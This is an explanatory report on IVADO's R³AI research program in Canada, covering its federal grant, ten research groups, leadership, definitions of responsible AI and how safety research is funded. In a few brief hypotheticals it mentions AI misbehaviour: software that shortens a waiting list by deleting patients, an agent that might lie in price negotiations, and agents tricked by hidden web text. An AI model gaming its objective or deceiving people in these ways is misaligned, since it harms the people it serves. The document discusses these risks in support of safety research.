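# IVADO's R³AI program on robust, reasoning and responsible AI

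## IVADO, its federal grant and its ten research groups

R³AI is a Canadian research program on artificial intelligence (AI), now in its fourth year. The name stands for "robust, reasoning and responsible AI" (IAR³ in French), which roughly means AI that rests on sound models, can explain its conclusions, and is ethical and inclusive. IVADO, a Montreal-based consortium of five Quebec universities, runs the program with a federal grant of C$124.5 million over seven years. It has organized the research around ten groups, including one on AI safety and others on machine learning, neuroscience, drug discovery, hospitals and supply chains.

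### The consortium

Université de Montréal and its two affiliated schools, Polytechnique Montréal (engineering) and HEC Montréal (business), launched IVADO in 2016, according to Innovations of the World's *IVADO*, a promotional profile. In February 2022, IVADO (2022) still introduced itself by its full name, the Institute for Data Valorization. It started with an earlier federal grant of C$93 million for a project called *Données au service des Canadiens* ("data in the service of Canadians"). The three founders' partners in R³AI are McGill University in Montreal and Université Laval in Quebec City.

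IVADO connects existing research centres with one another and with industry, and it pays for joint work. One of those centres is Mila, Montreal's machine-learning institute, to which several R³AI leaders also belong. According to IVADO's *Our answers to your most frequently asked questions*, the consortium is not a research centre itself, conducts no research projects at its own institute and does not directly host students. The research takes place in professors' own university groups, often alongside work that other funders support, so a paper by an R³AI researcher is not necessarily a product of R³AI.

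### The federal grant

The money comes from the Canada First Research Excellence Fund (CFREF), called Apogée in French. The federal government created the fund in 2014 to help universities and colleges become world leaders in fields where they are already strong. Canada's three research agencies, which cover health, natural sciences and engineering, and the social sciences and humanities, share responsibility for it (Government of Canada, 2023). CFREF invests about C$200 million a year but holds a competition only once every seven years, so each round commits about C$1.4 billion.

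The Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *Application process* gives the rules for the round that R³AI entered. Only postsecondary institutions may hold a grant, and each may lead one proposal per competition. Grants last seven years and have no minimum or maximum amount. Institutions may spend up to a quarter of a grant, which would be about C$31 million for R³AI, on the indirect costs of research.

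The grants also cannot be renewed. A university that already held one could apply again in the same field only with "a bold, new vision" and a challenge that did not directly continue the old project. This applied to Université de Montréal, because IVADO's first project still had a year and a half to run when the second grant arrived. The rule may partly explain the new project's ambitious official title, which begins "Shifting Paradigms".

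Other rules partly explain the breadth of R³AI. Every proposal had to address at least one of five national challenges: health, resilient communities, food, clean resources and advanced technology. It also had to involve the social sciences and humanities, have a plan for equity, diversity and inclusion (EDI), and include research led jointly with Indigenous peoples or justify leaving it out. Among proposals that scored well on everything, the fund would choose by their potential for world-leading research in areas of long-term economic advantage to Canada. A proposal devoted to AI safety alone would have had difficulty meeting those terms.

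The selection took about a year. Institutions submitted letters of intent by 5 April 2022 and full applications by 31 August 2022. Outside experts and a multidisciplinary panel reviewed the full applications, a selection board interviewed the finalists, and a steering committee of agency presidents and deputy ministers gave final approval. According to the Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *2022 Competition*, 33 institutions submitted letters, 26 were invited to apply in full, 18 reached the interview, and 11 won. Université de Montréal received C$124,580,996 for R³AI, about 9 percent of the round's funding and the fifth-largest of the 11 awards. The largest, almost C$200 million, went to the University of Toronto for automated laboratories that search for new materials.

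The C$124.5 million federal grant often appears beside a larger figure, C$500 million. When IVADO (2023) announced the award on 28 April, it expected to use the grant to generate that total over seven years for research, teaching and knowledge transfer. The grant makes up about a quarter of the total, and the other C$375 million or so was a forecast. CFREF expects such money to come from universities' own resources and those of their partners. More than 150 businesses and civil-society organizations had backed the application, and IVADO planned for the universities to hire 48 professors. The C$124.5 million is the safer figure for the program's size because it is the only part that the federal government awarded to R³AI.

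### IVADO and IVADO Labs

Federal descriptions of the project differ on who leads it. In its abstract, *R3AI*, the Canada First Research Excellence Fund names the leader as "IVADO Labs", which it describes as Université de Montréal's institute for AI research and transfer. On its results page, it names IVADO, as do the universities.

The IVADO consortium is separate from IVADO Labs, a firm that builds custom AI software for companies. The firm's founders, according to Innovations of the World's *IVADO Labs*, were the business executive Hélène Desmarais and Andrea Lodi, a specialist in mathematical optimization at Polytechnique Montréal. According to IVADO, the consortium covers levels 1 to 5 of the nine-level technology readiness scale, from scientific research to proof of concept, and the firm covers levels 5 to 9, from development to market launch.

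IVADO, the consortium, runs R³AI. It named the leaders of the research groups and issues the calls for proposals, and its chief executive's duties include carrying out the program. The formal recipient of the award is Université de Montréal, because CFREF pays only postsecondary institutions. The description in the federal abstract fits the consortium much better than the firm, IVADO Labs, so someone most likely wrote down the wrong name. Sharing a name with the consortium therefore does not make IVADO Labs' commercial projects R³AI research.

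### The ten research groups

The program works mainly through ten research groups, which IVADO calls *regroupements* or research clusters and numbers R1 to R10. Each group works on one theme. IVADO requires it to have a joint research strategy, a plan for putting results to use and measures of impact, to train young researchers, and to consider equity, diversity and inclusion in its own membership. The table draws on the aims and membership lists that IVADO publishes for each group, and its last column counts co-leaders and researchers together.

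| Group | Theme | What it sets out to do | People listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | AI and neuroscience | Describe the functions of conscious thought formally, to improve AI and to produce testable theories of the brain | 22 |
| R2 | Machine learning | Develop learning algorithms and methods for deciding under uncertainty, and help the other groups with theirs | 18 |
| R3 | Natural language processing | Build language systems with better-structured knowledge and less prejudice, and work with Indigenous stories | 22 |
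| R4 | Implementation science and responsible governance | Study why people and organizations adopt AI, and propose ways to govern it | 17 |
| R5 | Ethics, EDI and Indigenous engagement | Examine bias, explainability and social effects, and design research with the communities concerned | 21 |
| R6 | Molecules and materials | Use AI to choose experiments in the search for drugs, battery materials and carbon capture | 23 |
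| R7 | Environment | Analyze biodiversity and climate data, and direct drone surveys to the places where knowledge is thinnest | 16 |
| R8 | Health systems | Write guidelines for AI in health care, and study how developers and users deal with it in practice | 24 |
| R9 | Supply chains and mobility | Combine machine learning with optimization so that supply and transport systems withstand disruption | 32 |
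| R10 | AI safety and alignment | Keep AI systems controllable and true to their designers' intentions, and prevent misuse | 15 |

By this count the safety group, R10, is the smallest of the ten and the supply-chain group the largest, with about twice as many people. Headcount is a poor guide to effort, though, because the lists overlap heavily. Of the safety group's 15 members, 13 also appear in at least one other group, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-leads it, appears in four in total. Other groups also state safety aims, so any count of safety research in R³AI has to cover all ten. The language group wants systems that can follow moral principles, "in the spirit of Asimov's Laws of Robotics". The governance group plans to define what safe AI is and to propose rules that would help democracies withstand the risks of increasingly powerful systems.

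### From the award to the second round

On 27 March 2024, eleven months after the award, IVADO (2024) named 35 co-leaders for the groups, two to five for each. It had consulted its member universities and the wider AI research community for several months beforehand. It chose Bengio, Chris Pal of Polytechnique Montréal and Dhanya Sridhar of Université de Montréal for the safety group. The first funding phase ran from 2024 to 2026.

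In June 2026 IVADO opened a second funding round, worth up to C$20 million, for 2027 to 2030 (IVADO, 2026). This time teams have to compete. Existing groups may apply to continue, with the same leaders or new ones, and IVADO may add up to three new themes. It must keep all ten existing themes because covering them is part of the consortium's commitment to CFREF (IVADO, 2026). Full proposals were due on 19 November 2026. IVADO plans to announce its decisions on 5 February 2027 and start paying on 1 March, so the membership in the table may soon change.

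The June announcement lists the tenth theme as "Security", where the guidelines have "safety". French uses *sécurité* for both, so the difference most likely comes from translation rather than a new direction for the group.

### Leadership

Bengio, a professor at Université de Montréal and one of the pioneers of modern AI, was IVADO's first scientific director and the architect of the R³AI vision. Four co-directors joined him on the management team in October 2023 (IVADO, 2023). In March 2025 he became special advisor and founding scientific director, partly to have more time for research on AI safety and for international AI policy, according to IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025). He stayed on IVADO's scientific committee and continued to co-lead the safety group.

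Aaron Courville, a machine-learning researcher at Université de Montréal who wrote the textbook *Deep Learning* with Bengio and Ian Goodfellow, filled the post on an interim basis. IVADO made his appointment permanent on 30 April 2025 (IVADO, 2025). He also belongs to the safety group.

Pal joined the management team in March 2026. IVADO's *Christopher Pal Appointed Interim Co-Scientific Director* (2026) describes a narrower job than Courville's: Pal took over scientific and international activities from Foutse Khomh, a software engineering researcher at Polytechnique Montréal, while Courville remained scientific director. Bengio, Courville and Pal all belong to the safety group, so safety researchers have helped set the program's scientific direction throughout. That gives them influence over priorities but does not show how much money safety work receives.

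IVADO's chief executive also changed in 2026. Luc Vinet, a theoretical physicist and former rector of Université de Montréal, had held the post since August 2021, and IVADO (2025) had extended his term to 31 May 2026. His successor is Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, a professor at Polytechnique Montréal who specializes in risk management and helped develop the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, a set of ethical principles. She had led CIRANO, a Montreal research centre on organizations, for ten years. CIRANO (2026) gave her starting date as 1 September 2026, and IVADO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin* now presents her as chief executive.

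### Five technical terms

Machine-learning systems learn from examples and usually do well on new cases that resemble those examples. Researchers call a case that differs from them in some important way *out-of-distribution*. For a phone that has learned to recognize its owner's bare face, the same face in ski goggles is out-of-distribution. The federal abstract lists poor performance on such cases as the first of two obstacles that R³AI is meant to overcome.

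*Robustness* is the wider notion. A robust system keeps working acceptably when conditions change or when someone tries to make it fail. For example, a spam filter is robust if it still catches an advertisement after the sender respells "free money" with zeros and threes.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Suppose a video service wants to keep its customers happy and trains its software to maximize viewing time. The software may learn to keep people watching until three in the morning, which the training rewarded but nobody wanted. The safety group uses the word in this sense. The federal abstract uses "misalignment" differently, to describe the second of its two obstacles, a poor fit between how organizations deploy AI and the ethical, legal and social conditions around it.

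*Interpretability* covers methods for finding out why a model produces a given output. If a bank's model rejects a mortgage application, these methods might show that the applicant's postal code counted more than their income. IVADO often speaks of "explainable" AI, a closely related idea.

A *language-model agent* is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that takes actions as well as writing text. Asked about a dental appointment, an ordinary chatbot explains how to book one, while an agent opens the clinic's website, picks a free slot and fills in the form. If the agent makes a mistake, the patient can end up with the wrong appointment.

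## What the program means by robust, reasoning and responsible

IVADO has defined the three Rs several times, and the definitions have changed. IVADO (2022) published an early version in September 2022, a week after Université de Montréal applied for the grant. The federal abstract by the Canada First Research Excellence Fund describes the winning project. IVADO (2023) gave one-line definitions when it announced the award in April 2023, and Bengio explained the three Rs again at the launch in June, according to IVADO's *Towards a better digital future* (2023). IVADO's French brochure *Moteur d'une IA robuste, raisonnante et responsable* (2024) followed in February 2024, with an introduction credited to Vinet and Bengio. The current version is on IVADO's vision page.

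| Text | Robust AI | Reasoning AI | Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVADO, September 2022 | Copes with unknown environments | Is closer to human intelligence and better explained | Inspires ethical confidence and is as free as possible from bias |
| Canada First Research Excellence Fund, abstract | Works in uncertain, out-of-distribution settings | No separate definition | Fits the ethical, organizational, social, cultural and legal setting |
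| IVADO, April 2023 | Relies on sound models and applications | Is explainable, causal and modular | Is ethical and inclusive |
| IVADO, June 2023 | Adapts to new and unfamiliar data | Is not a black box | Does not convey or amplify biases |
| IVADO, February 2024 | Adapts quickly and properly to new contexts | Understands the world and can explain its decisions | Does not discriminate; effects on jobs and the environment also count |
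| IVADO, current | Adapts quickly and properly to new contexts | Develops its understanding of the world and can explain its decisions | Is ethical, inclusive and equitable, given its effects on the environment, work and representation |

### Robust

A robust AI system copes with situations unlike those it learned from, which current systems still handle badly. The program looks to neuroscience for a remedy. A driver who meets a flooded road for the first time has no practised response, but can stop and work out a detour from what they already know. R³AI's founders wanted to describe such abilities, which they call functions of conscious processing, precisely enough to build them into software. IVADO's description of the neuroscience group lists several, including applying knowledge in new contexts, reasoning about causes and reflecting on one's own thoughts.

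Causes matter here because a system that learns only which things occur together can fail when circumstances change. Suppose a delivery company's software learns that parcels run late whenever umbrella sales rise. If a half-price offer raises umbrella sales in a dry week, the software will wrongly predict delays. Software that treated rain as the cause of both the delays and the sales would not make this mistake.

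The federal abstract describes the same remedy more generally: specialists in AI and cognitive neuroscience would work together to narrow the gap between AI and human intelligence. IVADO's *The future of AI will be robust, reasoning and responsible* (2024), a summary of a magazine interview with Vinet and Bengio, gives this as an aim of the whole program.

Five of the six definitions of robustness concern new situations. The other, a one-line definition from April 2023, is "sound models and applications", which could describe almost any competent engineering. None of the six covers deliberate attacks, though engineers usually understand robustness to include resistance to them, and the safety group does study them.

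### Reasoning

"Reasoning" means both understanding how the world works and being able to explain one's decisions. These abilities do not always go together. A chess program can find an excellent move without being able to explain it. It is easy to explain why a parking meter rejects a coin, even though the meter has no understanding of how the world works. The April 2023 definition added a third property, "modular", meaning built from parts that engineers can examine, replace or recombine.

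The federal abstract lists only two obstacles, weak robustness and poor deployment, and treats reasoning as part of the remedy for weak robustness. By the launch in June 2023, reasoning had become a separate concern, with Bengio criticizing current systems as inscrutable black boxes. The February 2024 brochure went further and claimed that AI could not understand the world or explain its decisions. IVADO has dropped that claim from the current vision page, which only sets out what AI must learn to do. The change is sensible because such an absolute claim would be hard to defend today.

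The vision page recommends algorithms that mimic the human brain, to make AI easier to deploy and to build trust in it. The case for mimicking the brain is weaker for explanation than for robustness, because people are often wrong about why they did something, and a system that worked like a brain could have the same fault.

Vinet wrote in IVADO's annual report for 2023–2024 that the team had conceived R³AI before the advent of the major AI models. Language models can now produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, and it is harder to find out whether that explanation describes what actually produced the answer. The safety group has taken up this question, but under the general definition, a system only has to be able to explain itself.

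### Responsible

Of the three terms, "responsible" has changed the most in meaning. The federal abstract uses it broadly, to mean a good fit between AI and its setting. It proposes to achieve this through a "science of AI adoption" that includes attention to equity and solutions that researchers develop with users, under-represented groups and Indigenous peoples.

At the launch, "responsible" mainly meant free from bias. Bengio's third criticism of existing AI was that it conveys and amplifies people's conscious and unconscious prejudices. In its English report, IVADO calls this a "lack of accountability", which is a different problem. If a bank's software rejects good applicants from one neighbourhood, it is biased even if the bank is accountable, meaning that someone there has to answer for the rejections. The label probably comes from the French *responsabilité*, which can mean both responsibility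 and accountability.

Eight months later, the brochure still listed discrimination first, but added upheaval in the labour market, possible job losses and a very large environmental impact. The current page includes bias and those additions in a list of social effects that also covers representation and ends with "and so on".

Bias and inequality are central to the program's work on equity. IVADO's *Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion Action Plan 2025-2030* (2026) covers discriminatory software in hiring, housing and justice, algorithms that misgender people, and the use of Indigenous data without benefit to the communities it came from. Its solutions include involving members of the affected groups in the design and evaluation of AI systems. Mélanie Bosc, IVADO's deputy chief executive, calls equity, diversity and inclusion "a fundamental component" of its approach.

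### Two ambiguous words: "misalignment" and *sûreté*

The federal abstract describes a "misalignment" between AI and its setting, which calls for different remedies from misalignment in the technical sense. An example of the abstract's sense is a hospital whose X-ray software does exactly what its designers intended, but which has no rule about who answers for a missed tumour. A new hospital policy could solve that problem. Software designed to shorten the hospital's waiting list would be misaligned in the technical sense if it did so by deleting patients from the list, and fixing it would call for a different objective or different training.

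The safety group's description on IVADO's list of research groups links technical misalignment to current harms, particularly violations of the rights of marginalized groups, and to the possible loss of control of very powerful AI. One case can therefore involve both senses of "misalignment", but they are still different. Reading the federal abstract's "misalignment" in the technical sense would wrongly suggest that half of the original project was about AI safety.

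In English, IVADO names the tenth theme "safety" on its page for the 2026 call and "Security" in its announcement. In the French guidelines, IVADO (2026) calls it *la sûreté*, which can mean either one. Safety usually means preventing harm of any kind, including accidents, and security means protection against attackers. Canada's nuclear safety regulator and its airport security agency both have *sûreté* in their French names.

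"Safety" is almost certainly the right word here, since the group's French title is *Sûreté et alignement de l'IA* and its English title is "AI Safety and Alignment". The group also works on misuse by criminals and hostile states, so "security" describes part of its work. But a researcher who read only the English announcement could mistake the theme for cybersecurity and decide not to apply. A smaller problem is that the English guidelines end the list of themes with "supply chains and safety", which looks like one theme but must be counted as two for the list to reach ten.

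Elsewhere, the distinction between security and safety matters to IVADO's partners. NSERC, the federal agency for natural sciences and engineering, used both words when it announced a joint Canadian-French call with IVADO on "the security and safety of embedded AI".

### The three Rs in supply chains and forests

Two research groups showed what the three Rs meant in their own fields when they presented their plans at a meeting of all ten groups in October 2024. The slides are in IVADO's *Forum des Regroupements de recherche IAR3* (2024).

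For the supply-chain group, robust software should cope with changes in the data and make decisions that hold up when the future is uncertain. A warehouse plan, for example, should still work if a strike closes the port. For reasoning, the group would give up a little efficiency to get plans that are more stable and easier to interpret. This matters in practice because one of the difficulties the group lists is that decision-makers do not follow the software's recommendations. "Responsible" means finding a good compromise among customers, suppliers, employees, shareholders, the public and governments.

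The environment group wants models that work across places, periods and species, with examples from the northern and temperate forests of Canada and the tropical forests of Panama and Brazil. Its reasoning models would capture ecological causes so that they could guide action. "Responsible" means considering the needs of affected communities. The group's example was the Łíídlįį Kų́ę́ First Nation, shown with a site before and after a fire.

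Robustness kept nearly the same meaning in both fields, but responsibility did not. One group balances the interests of everyone with a stake in a business network, while the other gives priority to the people who live with the consequences. Neither version is mainly about bias, the meaning Bengio gave the word at the launch. This flexibility helps a program that covers such different fields, but it also allows two groups to report progress on responsible AI when they have worked on different problems.

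### What the definition excludes

The three Rs exclude few projects. The clearest exclusion would be a project that only makes software slightly more accurate on familiar data, with no interest in new conditions, explanations or social effects. An advertiser's work on predicting clicks might be an example, but its developers could still claim an environmental benefit if the new version used less electricity.

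The projects IVADO has chosen confirm this breadth. In 2024 it opened a competition for small and medium-sized exploratory projects in line with the R³AI vision. According to the IVADO annual report, one team is finding limits on the errors that deep learning can make in scientific calculations, which fits "robust" well. Another is using AI to classify plant roots, which could help breeders develop soybeans for a changing climate. The root project is much less closely tied to the three Rs and fits better under another of the program's aims, using AI to speed up scientific discovery.

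The vision page does not list any unacceptable uses of AI either. In practice, however, IVADO (2026) requires ethics approval in its guidelines for the next round for research with people, animals, sensitive data or potential risks. IVADO also assesses whether a proposal fits R³AI, separately from its weighted score. But these checks apply to individual proposals, and reviewers can find little in the definition to help them turn one down.

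### Adoption and caution

R³AI has aimed from the start to get more people and organizations to use AI. Its official title ends with "and its Adoption", and when IVADO won the grant, Vinet promised to "increase AI adoption in all sectors". The February 2024 brochure treats obstacles to adopting more powerful AI as problems to overcome. The federal government had similar hopes, writing in its June 2023 news release of "doubling down on responsible AI to drive economic growth", alongside protecting Canadians.

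Protecting patients and encouraging the use of AI are often compatible goals. For example, doctors have good reason to avoid a diagnostic tool that fails in a new hospital, so making it reliable serves both patients and the people who want doctors to use it. The governance group also studies why people accept or resist AI, and that research could show when resistance is justified.

The conflict appears when the best course is to wait, or not to use a system at all. The general definitions include no test for recognizing such cases. IVADO's early argument about explanation has the same weakness. IVADO expected AI to become "better explained, reasoning, and thus more accepted", but a clear explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong, and accepting a system is good only if that acceptance is justified.

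A deeper disagreement concerns human-like reasoning. R³AI's founders wanted to narrow the gap between AI and human intelligence because they expected this to make AI more robust. For someone who fears losing control of very capable systems, the same research could increase the danger. Which view is right depends on whether a system that understands causes is also easier to direct, and the program's definitions don't establish whether it is.

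IVADO also has external reasons to favour AI adoption. In May 2024 the Quebec government announced C$8 million for IVADO, separate from the federal grant, to accelerate the use of AI in the province. For the 2027–2030 round, IVADO particularly encourages proposals that match Canada's national AI strategy, whose priorities include safe and trustworthy AI and faster adoption in sectors such as health, energy, transport and farming. Applicants may choose either priority, and the guidelines do not rank them.

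### Loss of control

None of the six definitions in the table mentions the possibility that people could lose control of AI. Sophie D'Amours, then rector of Université Laval, came closest in the award announcement when she said that worries about "the uncontrolled development of AI" were justified. That phrase most naturally refers to companies and laboratories working without enough oversight, and she immediately turned to AI's potential to improve people's lives.

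Bengio was more direct elsewhere. In April 2024 he was warning of many risks, including fraud, disinformation, systemic discrimination and loss of control of AI systems, according to *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), a profile in the Canadian higher-education magazine University Affairs. The brochure with his name on it, published two months earlier, gave discrimination, jobs and environmental impact as its examples.

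The program's age may partly explain why it omits loss of control, but not fully. On the vision page, IVADO traces R³AI to limits that it saw while working with hundreds of organizations, "rather than an abstract prediction", and a company would not have reported loss of control as a problem in 2021. But IVADO has since revised the page, which now mentions Courville's scientific leadership and the rise of AI agents. IVADO concludes that both confirm the original vision.

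Concern about loss of control seems to have entered R³AI through a new research group on safety. In an article published on the day of the award, IVADO (2023) counted nine groups but named only eight themes, which included neither safety nor governance. The February 2024 brochure lists nine groups in one place and ten in another, and by March there were ten. The unnamed ninth group was probably governance, because the federal abstract already promised a science of adoption. If so, IVADO added the safety group after it won the grant.

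### The case for a broad definition

The best reason to define responsible AI broadly is that technical and social failures often occur together. Suppose a skin-cancer detector was trained on photographs of mostly light-skinned patients. Photographs of dark-skinned patients may then be out of distribution, so a mistake on one would be both a failure of robustness and an example of bias. More varied data might correct both, but it will not be enough if the clinic also has no way for patients to challenge a result. A researcher would probably need to study both the software and the clinic's rules to find all of these problems.

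Other safety funders have accepted part of this argument. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, counts social, ethical and governance questions as part of AI safety. Its *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), part of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program, invited proposals led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. But the call starts from the safety challenges of advanced AI, so its scope is narrower than that of IVADO's definition.

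The main objection to IVADO's definition of responsible AI is that it sets no priorities. It can show why bias, working conditions, energy use and control all matter, but not how much attention each should get or what to give up when money is short. A study of data centres' electricity use and a study of AI systems that resist being switched off could both qualify as responsible AI, and the definition gives no reason to fund one before the other.

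## How the money is allocated and how much safety research can receive

IVADO's definition sets no priorities, so the program's actual priorities depend on how IVADO divides its money. The federal grant pays for research groups, new professors, postdoctoral fellows, small exploratory projects, training and work with companies. IVADO has published totals for some of these, but does not appear to have published one for safety. The best guide to safety funding is IVADO's competition for 2027 to 2030, in which one safety group could receive up to C$650,000 a year.

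### Where the grant goes

The ten research groups are the centre of the program, but their budget is about a quarter of the grant. In its 2023–2024 annual report, IVADO put that budget at C$30 million over seven years, plus the equivalent of six full-time staff. The groups had 176 co-leaders and researchers when they started work in autumn 2024. An even split of the C$30 million would have given each person about C$24,000 a year.

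The table compares the groups with the other main parts of the program. Its figures come from the annual report and two later IVADO announcements, *Professors shaping the future of artificial intelligence in Canada* (2025) and a notice about exploratory projects (2025).

| Part of the program | Scale | Amount given by IVADO |
|---|---|---|
| Research groups | Ten groups | C$30 million over seven years |
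| Professorships | More than 40 planned, 30 filled by November 2025 | Up to C$300,000 each in start-up support |
| Exploratory projects | Ten in 2024–25 | Not given |
| Postdoctoral fellowships | 11 research projects chosen in 2024 | Not given |
| Training | Nine free online courses, and custom courses for organizations | Not given |
| Joint research with industry | More than 200 projects in 2023–2024 | C$24.3 million since April 2023, from several sources |

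Start-up support for 40 professors could cost up to C$12 million. A committee chooses the professors for the quality of their records and research, and also applies EDI principles. IVADO's description of their fields mentions deep learning, language, drug discovery, the environment, governance and autonomous systems. It does not mention AI safety, but professors in several of those fields could work on it, and their start-up money would then support safety research without appearing in the safety group's budget.

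The exploratory projects mainly pay for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The fellowships IVADO awarded in 2024 also cover a wide range of fields, from health and agriculture to political science. Any of these projects or fellowships could include some safety work, but IVADO did not reserve a share of the funding for it.

Of the C$24.3 million in the last row of the table, C$8.4 million came from companies rather than the federal grant. The Quebec government's separate C$8 million pays for two further programs, one for joint research with industry and one that helps 15 small companies a year build AI into their business.

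The joint call with France supported ten projects with C$3,292,500, according to NSERC, an average of about C$329,000 each. Three federal research agencies were partners in the call, and NSERC's announcement does not separate their money from IVADO's. The projects listed in IVADO's *Canada-France partnership to support research on artificial intelligence* (2025) include one by Jackie Cheung of McGill on testing generative AI in real-world conditions, one by Gauthier Gidel of Université de Montréal that uses synthetic data from generative models, and one on treatments for gastrointestinal cancer.

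By a rough calculation, about C$50 million or more of the grant has no published breakdown. The research groups account for C$30 million and professors' start-up support for perhaps C$12 million to C$14 million, and the universities may take up to C$31 million for indirect costs. The rest is for fellowships, exploratory projects, training, transfer, staff and anything else. Safety research may get some of it, but nobody outside IVADO can tell how much.

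By February 2024, IVADO expected C$446 million from partners such as universities and companies, which would bring the total to C$570.5 million. That was C$70.5 million more than it had forecast ten months earlier. These partners have their own priorities, so readers can't reliably estimate safety funding by assuming that it gets a fixed share of their money.

### The first round

IVADO does not appear to have published what each group received from 2024 to 2026. Its annual report lists only the combined C$30 million, and IVADO gave no budgets when it named the co-leaders.

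IVADO will spend up to C$20 million on the second round. If the seven-year total is still C$30 million, about C$10 million was available for the first round, and ten equal shares would be C$1 million each. The safety group may have received much more or less than that, because IVADO could have raised the total or divided the first-round money unequally.

Some groups passed on part of their money through small competitions. The health group offered up to C$25,000 per project for work on AI in health care, according to a call from IVADO (2026). At least 80 percent had to go to salaries, which left at most C$5,000 for other expenses. A project like this might pay a student for part of a year but could buy little equipment. The governance group offered C$100,000 for up to four projects, according to IVADO (2025).

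In its answers to applicants, IVADO rules out internal calls in the next round, from 2027 to 2030, and requires teams to define all their projects at the start. This should make it easier to see what the money is for, but it could be awkward for safety research, where the problems change quickly. Suppose that in 2028 someone discovers a new way to trick AI agents with text hidden in web pages. The safety group could not open a competition for ideas about it. It would have to fit the problem into a project it had already planned and explain the change in its annual report to IVADO.

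### Late letters and a divided group

The first round had management difficulties as well as financial ones. Réjean Roy, IVADO's director of training and knowledge mobilization, described them at a meeting of CFREF-funded programs in Toronto in May 2025. In *Leading Large and Diverse Teams*, Roy (2025) explained that IVADO first held large meetings with all the members and then gave the co-leaders their missions orally, one by one. Six to eight months later, it sent mandate letters setting out its expectations. This caused confusion, because people "had heard what they wanted to hear".

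IVADO had named the co-leaders at the end of March 2024. If the delay began then, the letters arrived between late September and late November, around the time the groups publicly presented their plans. The first phase was due to end in 2026, so some groups may have spent much of it without written instructions.

One group also had "major problems", according to Roy, because its members held two visions that they could not reconcile. Some of the trouble predated the program. IVADO spoke separately to the four people at the centre of the dispute, found a go-between and acted as an outside mediator. It then settled which decisions belonged to IVADO and which were scientific, and told the whole group the result. Roy did not name the group, and nothing in the account indicates that it was the safety group.

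Roy recommended writing terms of reference before work starts and including a procedure for settling disputes in every mandate letter. The new competition follows the first recommendation quite closely. Each group must have a single principal investigator, whereas existing groups have up to five co-leaders, and applicants must define everyone's role. IVADO does not ask applicants for a dispute procedure, though it could still include one in the winners' mandate letters.

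This account comes from a talk that Roy, who works for IVADO, gave to help other programs avoid the same mistakes. Roy's candour is useful, but it can't replace an independent review. No outside critic appears to have published a similar examination of how R³AI is managed or accounts for its money.

### The competition for 2027 to 2030

IVADO plans to support about 8 to 12 groups with the C$20 million. Each can receive up to C$1.95 million over three years, an amount IVADO calls "indicative" in its English guidelines but the maximum in French. Ten groups at that ceiling would use C$19.5 million, almost the whole budget. Twelve groups could receive no more than C$1.67 million on average, so at least some would get less than the ceiling.

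The requirement to keep all ten existing themes is the strongest protection for safety in the rules, because IVADO cannot drop it in favour of more popular subjects. But the requirement does not guarantee safety its own group or a minimum amount of funding. If IVADO funds only eight groups, at least one must cover more than one theme. For example, a machine-learning group might propose three projects on faster training and one on safety, and claim to cover both themes.

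Teams apply in two stages, starting with a letter of intent of up to five pages in English or six in French. IVADO then invites a limited number of teams to write full proposals. It expects most of those to succeed, so the first stage matters most. IVADO planned to finish that stage by 15 September 2026. It judges the letters partly on how well the proposals would work together as a set, so a good safety proposal could benefit if few others cover the theme, but could lose out if it overlaps with a stronger one.

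Teams that reach the second stage must let IVADO publish their project titles, summaries and members' names. This should help outsiders see who wants to do safety research, although IVADO did not promise to publish the budgets.

A selected group receives the second and third years of its three-year funding only if it has spent at least 70 percent of the previous year's budget and IVADO has approved its progress report. A safety team that took eight months to find a suitable researcher could have trouble meeting the spending requirement, though IVADO says it will consider recruitment delays case by case.

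### How IVADO scores the proposals

Scientific quality counts for 50 percent of the score, expected results and impact for 30 percent, and the work plan, team and budget for the remaining 20 percent. Outside experts on the proposed themes assess these parts.

IVADO judges strategic fit separately. A committee of its scientific leaders and outside experts considers whether a proposal matches the aims of R³AI and, at the second stage, how well the team collaborates with others. This assessment does not count toward the percentage score and has no pass mark. IVADO's leaders make the final decision, so a proposal with excellent science but a weak link to R³AI could succeed or fail depending on how they use the two assessments.

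This arrangement could create conflicts of interest. Courville and Pal, for example, help lead IVADO's science and also belong to several current groups, so either could have an interest in a proposal that comes before the committee. IVADO requires everyone eligible for funding to complete a conflict-of-interest form, but its guidelines do not say when a committee member must step aside.

EDI comes into all three weighted parts of the score, though IVADO does not give it a percentage of its own. Under scientific quality, a team explains how it takes EDI into account at every stage, from choosing a question to sharing the results. Under impact, it describes the consequences for under-represented groups that face systemic barriers. The team's membership also has to reflect the diversity of the community. Funded groups will have to report on EDI.

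There is no equivalent criterion for safety. Applicants must identify "key research risks", but the application form describes these as administrative, technical and scientific risks associated with the research. A team might reasonably list late data or a method that does not work. Suppose a supply-chain group wants to build an AI agent that negotiates prices with trucking companies. The group would have to explain how it recruits students fairly and how the agent might affect small firms owned by people from under-represented groups, but no criterion specifically covers whether it will test the agent for lying to the truckers.

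One reason to treat safety differently from EDI is that every group hires people and can say something useful about fair recruitment, while a safety statement from a team that classifies plant roots would probably be a formality. Having its own theme is a weaker reason to leave safety to specialists, because EDI has one too and IVADO did not leave EDI to specialists. Rather than require a safety statement from everyone, IVADO might do better to ask only the teams that build AI agents or more capable general methods how they will look for harmful behavior.

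Safety researchers can still do well under the existing criteria. IVADO gives better robustness and interpretability as an example of scientific impact. It also encourages work on national priorities, which may help a safety proposal but places no obligation on the other groups.

### What one safety group could receive

The table shows how much of the C$20 million safety research would get in four cases. In the first, a group splits its money equally between safety and another theme. In the second, IVADO divides the full amount equally among 12 groups.

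| Case | Over three years | Per year | Share of the round | Share of the whole grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of one group at the ceiling | C$975,000 | C$325,000 | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| One of 12 equal groups | C$1.67 million | C$556,000 | 8.3% | 1.3% |
| One group at the ceiling | C$1.95 million | C$650,000 | 9.75% | 1.6% |
| Two groups at the ceiling | C$3.9 million | C$1.3 million | 19.5% | 3.1% |

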